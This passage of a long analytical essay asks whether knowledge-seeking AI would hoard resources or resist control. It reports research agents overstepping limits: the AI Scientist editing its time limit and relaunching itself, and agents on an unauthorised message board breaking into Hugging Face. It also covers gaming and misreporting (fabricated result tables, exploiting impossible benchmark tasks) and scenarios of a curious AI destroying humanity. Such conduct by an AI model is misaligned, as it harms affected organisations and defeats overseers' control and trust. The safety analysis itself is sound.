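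The agents trained without using the game score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An ant-like robot learned something like walking. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than agents that acted at random.

Burda and colleagues suspect the agents did so well because designers make games that keep showing new things to players who make progress. This seems right, so curiosity may not be as useful in places that nobody designed to be interesting.

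### Why the agents avoided dying

Game software normally tells the learning algorithm when a game ends, which can teach an agent to survive even without curiosity. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive can reach a high score. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-game signal, so that dying became an ordinary event that returned the agent to the start.

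The agents still avoided dying. According to the paper, this is because death is boring, as it returns the agent to the part of the game it has seen most often and predicts best. In Breakout, the bricks go back to a neat, familiar wall, whereas a long rally leaves an increasingly complicated pattern.

An agent rewarded only for curiosity can still have a good reason to survive. Suppose it earns 1 per step in a part of the game that it can't yet predict, and dying sends it back through 100 familiar steps worth 0.1 each. If it discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth 100, and dying reduces that by about 57. But if its surroundings have become more predictable than the start of the game, it would earn more by dying.

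Death avoidance in these trained agents looks like the self-preservation that instrumental convergence predicts, but the evidence that boredom caused it is fairly weak. The paper reports the behavior as an observation, and none of its experiments isolates the cause. In Breakout, hitting the ball both creates new patterns and keeps the agent alive, so survival may be only a by-product of seeking new patterns. One could test the boredom explanation by restarting some agents in an unfamiliar place after each death. If boredom is the cause, those agents should be less careful to avoid dying.

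Death in a game is also not much like being switched off, because the agent loses time and keeps its future. Some of the same researchers, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, illustrate this with a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. Suppose the room would raise the value of her future from 100 to 200. If failure only sends her back to the start, as in the example above, she should try when

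p × 200 + (1 − p) × 43 > 100

where p is her chance of success. That means any chance above about 36%. If a game over ended everything, she would need a chance above 50%.

The paper compared these two arrangements in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with locked doors and deadly obstacles, using agents that received no reward from the game. Agents explored more rooms when their curiosity reward continued to count after a game over than when a game over ended the count. This is consistent with the idea that permanent death makes a curious agent more cautious, though the experiment did not measure how many risks the agents took.

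### Playing with skulls and lasers

Curious agents that avoid dying don't necessarily avoid danger. The second paper's agents received a curiosity reward called random network distillation (RND). A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The reward is the second network's error, which tends to be large on unfamiliar screens.

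Most of these agents also received the game score. Once an agent was collecting all the points it could reliably get, it often began to play with hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them.

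In one game that the paper examines in detail, the curiosity reward jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and also when it lost a life. So even if the boring restart discourages dying, the moment of death may bring a small reward. These agents are very different from Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which values only its own survival.

### The noisy television

Noise never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck seeking it out. Burda and colleagues didn't see this in the games of their first study, so they built a test for it. They placed agents in a 3D maze with nine rooms and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never reached that room. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

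The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The paper reports the slowdown only as learning curves. Features that capture what the agent can affect didn't solve the problem, presumably because the agent's own action changed the channel. Reward for reaching the goal may have helped the agents that succeeded, and an agent driven by curiosity alone would have had less reason to leave the television.

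The RND paper gives clearer numbers. In its experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent that stood on the boundary between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge therefore couldn't predict which room it would see next. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth across such a boundary. All three agents in this table also received the game score:

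| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Reward for prediction errors | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with this kind of curiosity than with none. Its own controls were unreliable, which gave it a source of noise like the television's. But in Venture it did almost as well as RND, so the damage depends a lot on the game.

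RND avoids the trap at the room boundary because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the imitator can learn it. But the reward measures only how unfamiliar a screen is, not how much the agent learns about how the game works, so a television that never showed the same picture twice might still attract the agent. Burda and colleagues accepted this kind of reward partly because information gain is hard to calculate when an agent learns from many copies of a game at once. The best-known successes of artificial curiosity therefore come from agents that seek surprise or novelty, and are only indirect evidence about agents that seek information.

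### Keys, and the failure to save them

Montezuma's Revenge also contains a simple resource, keys that the agent can pick up and use to open one door each. In the runs without a game reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and 21 in one run. Their game scores rose as well, which Burda and colleagues attribute to the agents having to do things like fetch a key to reach new rooms. The scores didn't stay high, because the agents had no incentive to repeat these actions once they were familiar.

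Nobody rewarded these agents for having keys or told them what keys were for, so they are a fairly clean example of curiosity leading an agent to acquire something useful. It is less clear that they picked up the keys in order to open doors. Picking up an object is itself novel, and an agent may simply have learned that doing so brings a curiosity reward.

Saving keys would be better evidence of planning. To finish the first level, the agent has to enter a room behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, so the agent has to leave two of the easier doors shut. The RND agents rarely did this. Burda and colleagues explain that opening the easier doors earns game points immediately, and that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. They also say their method can't handle exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time. The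 agents' failure to stockpile keys is therefore weak evidence about an agent that seeks only knowledge, because the game score gave these agents a reason to use their keys early. An agent that planned further ahead and got no reward for points might well save them.

### Voyager's search for diverse things

Resources matter much more in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools that let them gather better materials. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays it using the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out and checks whether it worked. The agent keeps the successful programs and reuses them. Its prompt gives it the goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible".

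In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the language-model agents it competed with. It also travelled 2.3 times as far. The table gives the average number of rounds that each agent took to reach each level of tool, with the number of successful runs out of three:

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |
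| Voyager without saved programs | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | never |
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

Each agent had three runs, so luck may partly explain the diamond result in particular, but the gap between Voyager and the other agents on the simpler tools is large.

Voyager's full prompt also tells it to look for rare resources, upgrade its tools with better materials and become the best Minecraft player in the world. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that an agent told only to discover things will accumulate materials and better tools. Other instructions tell it to repeat a task only when necessary and never to build a shelter, even at night. The instructions may explain both why Voyager gathers resources and why it doesn't appear to hoard them or protect itself. Wang and colleagues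 also measure discovery largely by counting new items, so acquiring things was nearly the goal.

GPT-4 also started with a lot of information about Minecraft. It occasionally proposed crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, so its proposals evidently drew on something other than its observations. When the researchers replaced its proposed tasks with random ones, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items, because many tasks are too hard before the agent has completed others. So discovery in Minecraft requires getting materials in roughly the right order, but Voyager didn't have to learn that order from scratch.

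### Learning recipes without knowing the game

*ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) comes closer to separating what an agent already knows about the game from what it learns by playing. Its Minecraft agent also uses a language model, but it sees letters instead of action names and has to work out what each action does. To find out whether making planks requires a log, it tries the action without one. If it never gets planks that way, it concludes that the log is necessary.

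In the ordinary game, Voyager made its first wooden tool in 8 steps on average, and ADAM needed 23. ADAM obtained a diamond faster, in 68 steps against Voyager's 113, and succeeded in all three runs, while Voyager succeeded in two. Yu and Lu then changed the crafting recipes so that they no longer matched what people have written about Minecraft. ADAM still obtained diamonds, while the agents they compared it with got no further than raw iron. This suggests that much of the apparent exploring skill of language-model agents in Minecraft comes from the text their models were trained on.

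ADAM's experiments show that an agent sometimes needs materials to gain knowledge, because it can't learn what a log is for without having one. While ADAM was learning, though, it could start each trial with any items it chose from those it had already seen, so it didn't need to gather supplies for each experiment. Providing materials this way could remove a knowledge-seeking agent's reason to gather them itself, at least until it needs something it hasn't been given.

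Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers shouldn't call most current language-model agents curious at all. To count as curious in their sense, an agent has to do four things:

- predict how the world will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions using what it observes
- choose actions for the improvement it expects from them
- retain what it has learned beyond the model's immediate context

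Voyager keeps the programs it writes, but it chooses tasks by asking GPT-4 for something novel and doesn't estimate how much it would learn from them. By this standard, it is following an instruction to explore rather than having an epistemic goal. Amayuelas and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and they leave open whether a language model could do something equivalent to this learning internally. Their distinction is still useful here because an agent that follows an instruction to explore may stop when told to.

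### Experiments with information gain

More recent experiments have tested information gain directly. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea simulated agents with six curiosity rewards in randomly generated mazes. Some rooms moved the agent about at random. Others were "sinks", which are easy to fall into from elsewhere, like the start of a game where the player returns after every death.

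The agents learned by counting what followed each action, so the researchers could calculate information gain directly. Agents that sought information gain were almost always the best at visiting every part of the maze quickly and building an accurate model of it. Seeking novelty was best for spreading visits evenly, and combining the two came close to the best result on all three measures. This supports the theoretical case for seeking information gain over surprise, though only in worlds small enough for agents to learn by counting.

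*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) extends the comparison to Dreamer, an agent that uses neural networks to learn a model of its world. Agents explored more thoroughly when they sought information gain than when they sought novelty, both in a small countable world and with Dreamer. For Dreamer, however, the information-gain reward was the KL divergence between the agent's estimates of its current state before and after each observation. This measures what the agent learns about its current situation rather than what it learns about how the world works. A random screen could keep changing that estimate, so this version may still be vulnerable to the noisy television.

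*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents trained on curiosity alone can't complete Game Boy games, which are substantially more complex than Atari games. The researchers instead used curiosity to search for interesting behaviour. They rewarded agents for reaching screens unlike those already in memory, kept the runs with the highest rewards, and added those runs to the next generation's memory. The search regularly found uses of a game's special mechanics, including some that a more conventional agent didn't know about or couldn't perform reliably.

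### Other players

In most of these experiments, the agent has nobody to take anything from. Two-player Pong is a partial exception. Burda and colleagues trained a single curious agent to control both paddles, and its rallies became so long that they broke the game software. In ordinary Pong against a computer opponent, the games also got longer, but the agent's score levelled off, which suggests that it was trying to keep the ball bouncing rather than win.

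This result is mildly encouraging because the agent had a reason to keep its opponent playing. But the experiments provide little evidence about competition, because the first had only one agent, and in the second, neither player could take something the other needed in order to learn.

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that plays a series of matches against an opponent. The agent receives the ordinary game reward plus a bonus for becoming less uncertain about the relics and the game's hidden settings. This bonus shrinks from match to match. If the agent took something its opponent needed, it would be hard to tell whether it did so out of curiosity or to win.

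None of these experiments gives a purely knowledge-seeking agent the chance to take resources that another agent needs. A test could put two agents in a building with many locked rooms and too few keys, and let one take the other's keys. Researchers could vary how much there is to learn in the rooms, and include some keys that open only rooms already seen by the agent that can take keys. If the theory of information gain is right, a farsighted agent would take the useful keys while it still had a lot to learn, leave the useless ones alone, and take fewer keys as it ran out of unfamiliar rooms.

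## Two proposals for safe AI built on knowledge: xAI's curious AI and Bengio's Scientist AI

The game-playing agents had no people around them to help or harm. Elon Musk has proposed giving a similar goal to an AI far more capable than any person and relying on that goal to keep people safe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes an AI that knows a great deal but does not seek more knowledge.

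### Musk's argument for a curious AI

Musk made an early version of the argument in April 2023, when he was planning a chatbot called TruthGPT. The Decoder (2023) reports that he thought an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to how people respect chimpanzees and wouldn't exterminate them.

Musk returned to the idea in July 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter about his new company, xAI. He said that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. According to Fortune (2023), he thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together.

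Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He was fairly modest about the idea, calling it "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety, according to TechCentral.

"Curious" seems to cover more than one goal here. xAI's own summary of the discussion, which a forum user reposted in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, describes truth-seeking as minimizing the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. An agent can reduce that error by learning about the world or by making the world simpler, so this goal is close to that of the prediction seeker that blinds itself. Musk's argument works better for an agent that wants to learn as much as it can. It then needs four premises:

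1. xAI can train an AI whose final goal is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would find people more interesting than anything else it could make with the matter and energy they use.
3. It would preserve whatever it found interesting.
4. Preserving people would mean letting them live freely and well.

### Being interested in people without caring about them

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep people in tanks and experiment on them.

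The comparison with chimpanzees has the same weakness. People find chimpanzees fascinating, but medical researchers spent decades infecting captive ones with hepatitis. Dazed (2023) noted that human curiosity about nature hasn't stopped people from destroying rainforests and wiping out species.

A defender could reply that people do these things for food, money or medicine, and that a purely curious AI would have no such motives. But it would also lack people's motives for sparing animals, such as pity. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes between valuing truth because it helps you reach your goals and valuing it for itself, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. The child presumably loves her parents too, while Musk's AI would value only truth.

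Musk's comparison with the planets also doesn't show that people are the most interesting thing an AI could make from their matter. It compares people with the solar system as it is now, but a powerful AI could make new things. Alexander asks whether it might prefer intelligent lizard-people, especially after studying humans for a thousand years. Or it might find that the least predictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

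*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a very efficient use of resources for producing truths.

### Whether destroying people would lose information

The best reply on Musk's behalf is that people are a complicated source of information that couldn't be restored once destroyed. The AI can't know today what it will want to find out about them in a thousand years. Sparing them would also take few resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI could use almost all the energy in the solar system and still leave people the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

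This is a good argument against destroying humanity hastily, but it is much weaker once the AI can record people. Suppose the AI could learn 1,000 bits from a town, and could use the town's land for an instrument that would yield 50 bits about something else. If it destroyed the town at the start, it would lose 950 bits overall. But if it first scanned the town and its inhabitants and got 990 of the 1,000 bits, it would lose only the remaining 10 by destroying the town, for a net gain of 40. Alexander predicts roughly this sequence, in which the AI scans everybody, vaporizes them, runs simulations from the scans, and eventually takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

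A defender could answer that living people go on to do new things, which a scan of them today would miss. But if the AI can simulate what they would do, it doesn't need the originals. Some of what it can't simulate is chance, which has no value to an AI that seeks information. An AI that seeks surprise does value chance, but it would prefer watching a screen of random bits to watching people.

The argument is strongest if the AI lacks the resources to simulate people accurately. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so studying living people may be the most energy-efficient way to find out what people would do. However, Alexander notes that crude simulations, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, might be enough for a curious AI.

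Even an AI that needs living people, and wants to see how they behave when they are free, doesn't need to leave many of them free. Suppose it compares n free people with n confined ones, and σ is the amount by which people vary in whatever it measures. The typical error in the difference between the groups is then

σ × √(2/n)

The error is 2% of σ with 5,000 people in each group and about 0.002% of σ with four billion in each. The extra people improve the answer, but the AI could probably learn more by using their land and energy for something else. It could therefore find humanity interesting and still have little interest in most people.

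A curious AI could also lose interest in people once it had nothing more to learn from them. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, the scientists went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI that lost interest in people would have no reason to leave them even their tiny share of the Sun's light.

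### What training for curiosity might produce

These objections assume that xAI could make an AI curious in the intended sense, which Alexander also doubts. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, but many different goals can lead to the rewarded behaviour. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate.

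Whether it would do so depends on a detail of its goal that the tests might never reveal. Suppose it knows 90% of the facts about a full solar system and could know 100% of the facts about an empty one. It should empty the solar system if its goal is to know the largest *share* of the facts, but leave it full if its goal is to know the largest *number* of facts. It would have gone to Guatemala under either goal, so going there doesn't show which one it has.

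Alexander says other AI companies face the same problem, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve. Companies that want AI to follow orders can practise on today's products, because customers pay for obedient AI. A maximally curious AI has less obvious uses in office work, so its developers would get less practice before they built a superintelligence.

A curious AI would also be harder to correct than an obedient one. Musk could tell an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to stop. This is a strong argument for obedience over curiosity, although Alexander admits that nobody can yet reliably train an AI to be obedient either.

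Musk also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for this. He says that if it did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals. Michael Cohen, one of the researchers, also worked on the theorem about explorers that destroy themselves. Scientist AI has two parts:

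- The *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a weight. A theory consists of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language. As with AIXI, simpler theories start with more weight.
- The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It approximates what one would get by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

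For example, suppose somebody asks whether a new drug will harm patients. One theory has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a 60% chance. The answer is then

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187

or about 19%. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would answer 1%, which is the sort of overconfidence that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

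The system has two parts because knowing how something works can be much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on one page of computer code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has the rules of some part of the world, it can generate practice cases for the inference machine, so more computation makes the answers more accurate even without new data.

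Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently from today's language models, which learn to continue text the way a person would. Bengio and colleagues fear that these models pick up human goals such as self-preservation as they learn. Scientist AI would record only that a certain person wrote a certain sentence. It would assess separately whether the sentence is true, and it would try to explain the writer's goals rather than imitate them.

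### Why it would have no use for resources

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They want Scientist AI to have a lot of intelligence, very few ways of acting, and no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained to give accurate probabilities that a photograph shows a cat doesn't have a goal, but it would if its training gave cats twice as much weight as dogs.

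More computation would help Scientist AI, as it would the machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike that machine, Scientist AI doesn't choose actions for their effect on its answers. Training changes only the numbers inside its neural networks, to fit a fixed set of data. Each properly posed question has one correct probability given those data and the prior, so a fully trained system couldn't choose a different answer that would get it a bigger computer. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long-term plan hard to carry out.

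The Scientist AI proposal leaves decisions about resources to the people who run the system. They would still have a reason to buy more processors, because they want better answers, and they might gather a lot of resources.

### Choosing experiments by information gain

A scientist also has to decide which experiments to do. Bengio and colleagues propose to choose them by expected information gain, the same quantity that KL-KSA maximizes. A separate neural network would learn to estimate it from imaginary experiments, as follows:

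1. Pick a possible experiment.
2. Pick a theory, with a probability equal to its weight.
3. Generate a result that the experiment might have if the theory were true.
4. Calculate how much more probable the result is under that theory than on average over all the theories, and take the logarithm.

An experiment generator would then propose experiments, choosing more informative ones more often. If three experiments would yield 3, 2 and 1 bits of information and the generator chose each with probability proportional to its bits, it would propose the first half the time, the second a third of the time and the last a sixth of the time. People would decide which to carry out, add the results to the data and start again.

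If the generator scores one short experiment at a time, then unlike KL-KSA, it has no reason to invest in better instruments. But this depends on what counts as an experiment. If "build a giant telescope and look through it" is on the list, that experiment could get the highest score.

The score also doesn't measure harm. If the 3-bit experiment involved infecting people with a virus, the generator in the example would still propose it half the time. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an experiment would cause harm, and reject the experiment if that probability is too high.

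They also worry that the AI might propose tampering with whatever measures its information gain. Their solution is to exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and to have the AI treat its own computations as though they were outside the world it is reasoning about. The second measure might keep the AI from proposing changes to its own code, but people would still have to recognise other kinds of tampering to exclude them.

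### How goals might arise anyway

A system that only answers questions can still change the world, because people act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an AI might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. They try to prevent this by training Scientist AI on data that its answers can't affect.

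Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. Suppose the AI says a bank has a 5% chance of failing, customers stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If it had said 90%, customers would have panicked and the chance would have been 90%. Both answers would be accurate, so an AI whose only goal is accuracy could give either, and its choice might determine whether the bank fails.

Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has a single correct answer, so the AI can't choose among several. But a forecast is of little use unless people see it, and it may be wrong once they do.

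A theory in the world model could fit all the data so far but also contain a hidden agenda, with instructions to give misleading answers later. Bengio and colleagues reply that these instructions would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits divide its prior weight by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would take many more. The theory could make up for this only by predicting the data better, and they expect a hidden agenda to make its predictions worse. This seems right for an agenda that is simply added to a good theory. It is less reassuring if the agenda comes with something that improves the predictions, and Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

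### LawZero's attempt at a proof

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a research organisation that is developing Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for Scientist AI's safety. The main requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never favours a version of the predictor because of what would happen if people used its predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Researchers can also use later observations to train a new version, but only as ordinary data.

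The paper illustrates this with a point that moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The published forecast of each step influences that step, so the predictor could steer the point. Nothing in the past data distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it pushes the point to the right at −3, it must push it equally hard to the left at +3. It therefore can't steer the point to +5 from everywhere, because that would mean pushing right at both −3 and +3.

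The predictor could still steer the point to 0, because pushing it towards the middle from both sides is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. A point that stays near the middle is easier to predict than one that wanders away, so the symmetry alone doesn't rule out a predictor that makes its world more predictable.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor:

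P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail checking its answers, raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. One harm that Bengio and colleagues consider is the concentration of resources in a single actor, which could be the AI itself. If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by approximate accuracy, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

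The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users, which can happen only if the guardrail misses the danger 100 times for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would make all 10,000.

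Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to illustrate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million failed to classify gradual manipulation as harmful, it might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. R would then be at least 10⁻⁶, far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if the flaw that made a predictor dangerous also made it more accurate on most questions. They admit that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R isn't small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

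The guardrail is also limited because it checks one answer at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is small enough to pass. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Designers therefore have to show separately that the total risk stays acceptable.

### Hidden goals and useful agents

Another objection is that a predictor could develop a goal inside its neural network and hide it behind honest-sounding answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to reason in statements that people can read, and gives each one a probability. A hidden goal would either show up in those statements or have to produce a long series of coordinated errors, which is unlikely according to their theorem. They concede that this doesn't completely solve the problem, because a network may have beliefs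 it can't put into words.

People may also not be content with a system that only answers questions. They could easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their guarantee doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor. They would put any goals such an agent needs into ordinary program code that people can inspect, and have the predictor check the agent's actions.

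*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, but the article argues that the system also needs independent verification and controls on what the agent can do. This is sensible, because accurately forecasting harm doesn't prevent it unless the agent is also stopped.

All this is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what must be achieved by the step that separates facts from people's claims, but they don't yet have a complete algorithm for it. They have also yet to test whether a predictor trained this way is accurate and cautious in practice.

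### Wanting knowledge and reporting a probability

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to build an observatory that would teach an AI 10 bits. An information-seeking AI values a future with the observatory at 10 and a future without it at 0, so it has a reason to get the observatory built. Musk's AI would have to rank futures the same way, because his argument relies on the AI preferring a future that contains people.

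Scientist AI would only estimate the probability that somebody will build the observatory. Say that the data support a probability of 30%. If training scores a forecast q by how well it matches the data, the score is

0.3 × log₂ q + 0.7 × log₂(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.3. Whether anyone builds the observatory doesn't affect the score, because the data determined the 0.3 in advance. The score ranks forecasts rather than possible futures, so it gives the AI no reason to want or oppose the observatory.

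This changes if the developers wait to see what happens and reward the AI for having been right. A forecast of 30% then receives an average penalty of 0.88 bits of surprise, even though it is the best forecast available, while a correct forecast of a certain outcome receives no penalty. The AI would do better in a future where the observatory's fate was certain, so training could favour versions of the AI that made it certain. The AI reports a probability of 30% in both cases, so nobody could tell from that number how it was trained.

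A ranking of futures can also come from outside the predictor. If a program uses the predictor to find the most informative experiment and then runs that experiment automatically, the whole system seeks information, even if the predictor itself has no goals.

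## Research agents that went beyond their limits to get time or information

Programs that choose experiments and run them automatically already exist, and some have tried to get around the limits people set for them. In 2024, a research system tried to give itself more time, and in 2026, hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems to look for information. A knowledge-seeking agent might do either, but so might an agent whose only goal is to finish its task.

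### A time limit that looked like an error

In August 2024 the company Sakana AI and several university researchers presented the AI Scientist, which used existing language models to do machine-learning research from start to finish. The researchers gave it a small working program and let it explore any research direction (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*). It proposed an idea, rated how interesting, novel and feasible the idea was, edited the program to test it, ran up to five experiments and wrote a paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

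In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the AI Scientist had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until somebody stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

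The system had little to gain from any of this. Extending the limit would have given it more time for an experiment it had already planned. A program that keeps starting itself by accident is a common kind of bug, though the relaunching may look like an attempt to reproduce. Lu and colleagues report no benefit to the system from the extra processes.

The way the system handled errors probably explains much of this behavior. If an experiment crashed or timed out, the software sent the error back to the language model to fix, up to four times. The model therefore received a timeout in the same form as a bug, and raising the time limit is one way to get rid of the error. The model's habit of fixing errors could also be useful. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their starting programs, and the model fixed the mistake in every run that went on to produce a paper.

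They recommended strict sandboxing (running the system in an isolated environment), limiting its storage, and blocking its internet access except to a database of scientific papers. Like the fixed budgets in AI mathematics, these measures restrict what a system can get without changing what it would do if it could get more.

The 2024 version of the AI Scientist is now out of date. A later version needs no human-written starting program and searches a branching tree of possible experiments, but neither change gives it a reason to respect a time limit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that a peer-reviewed workshop has accepted one paper from this line of work.

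### Invented results

Exceeding the time limit is weak evidence of the AI Scientist's ultimate goal, because an agent seeking knowledge and one seeking a finished paper would both have reason to run longer experiments. Its invented results are better evidence. An early version of the writing instructions told it to always include ablation studies, which test a method with one part removed to see what that part contributes. When the system hadn't run those tests, it sometimes made up an entire table of results.

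A made-up table helps complete a paper but adds nothing to what the agent knows. Lu and colleagues solved the problem by telling the agent to include only results it had directly observed. That this worked also suggests that the agent was following instructions about writing papers, rather than seeking knowledge and recording it in them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the 2026 case were far more capable, and their developers did try to isolate them. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved a research model used only internally and running with reduced safeguards.

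The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

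OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. From 8 July, about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these later joined the attack. By 12 July they had reached private databases and code at Hugging Face, which cut off their access the next day.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, which they hadn't intended. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring software would also check how they got their answers, though OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

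So the agents spent days investigating an obstacle that didn't exist, when they could have submitted their answers and passed. Like the machine that doubts its finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they already had what they needed but couldn't be sure of it. But their doubt gave them a much stronger motive to take risks than the machine has, because they expected the scorer to fail them.

### What the agents were looking for

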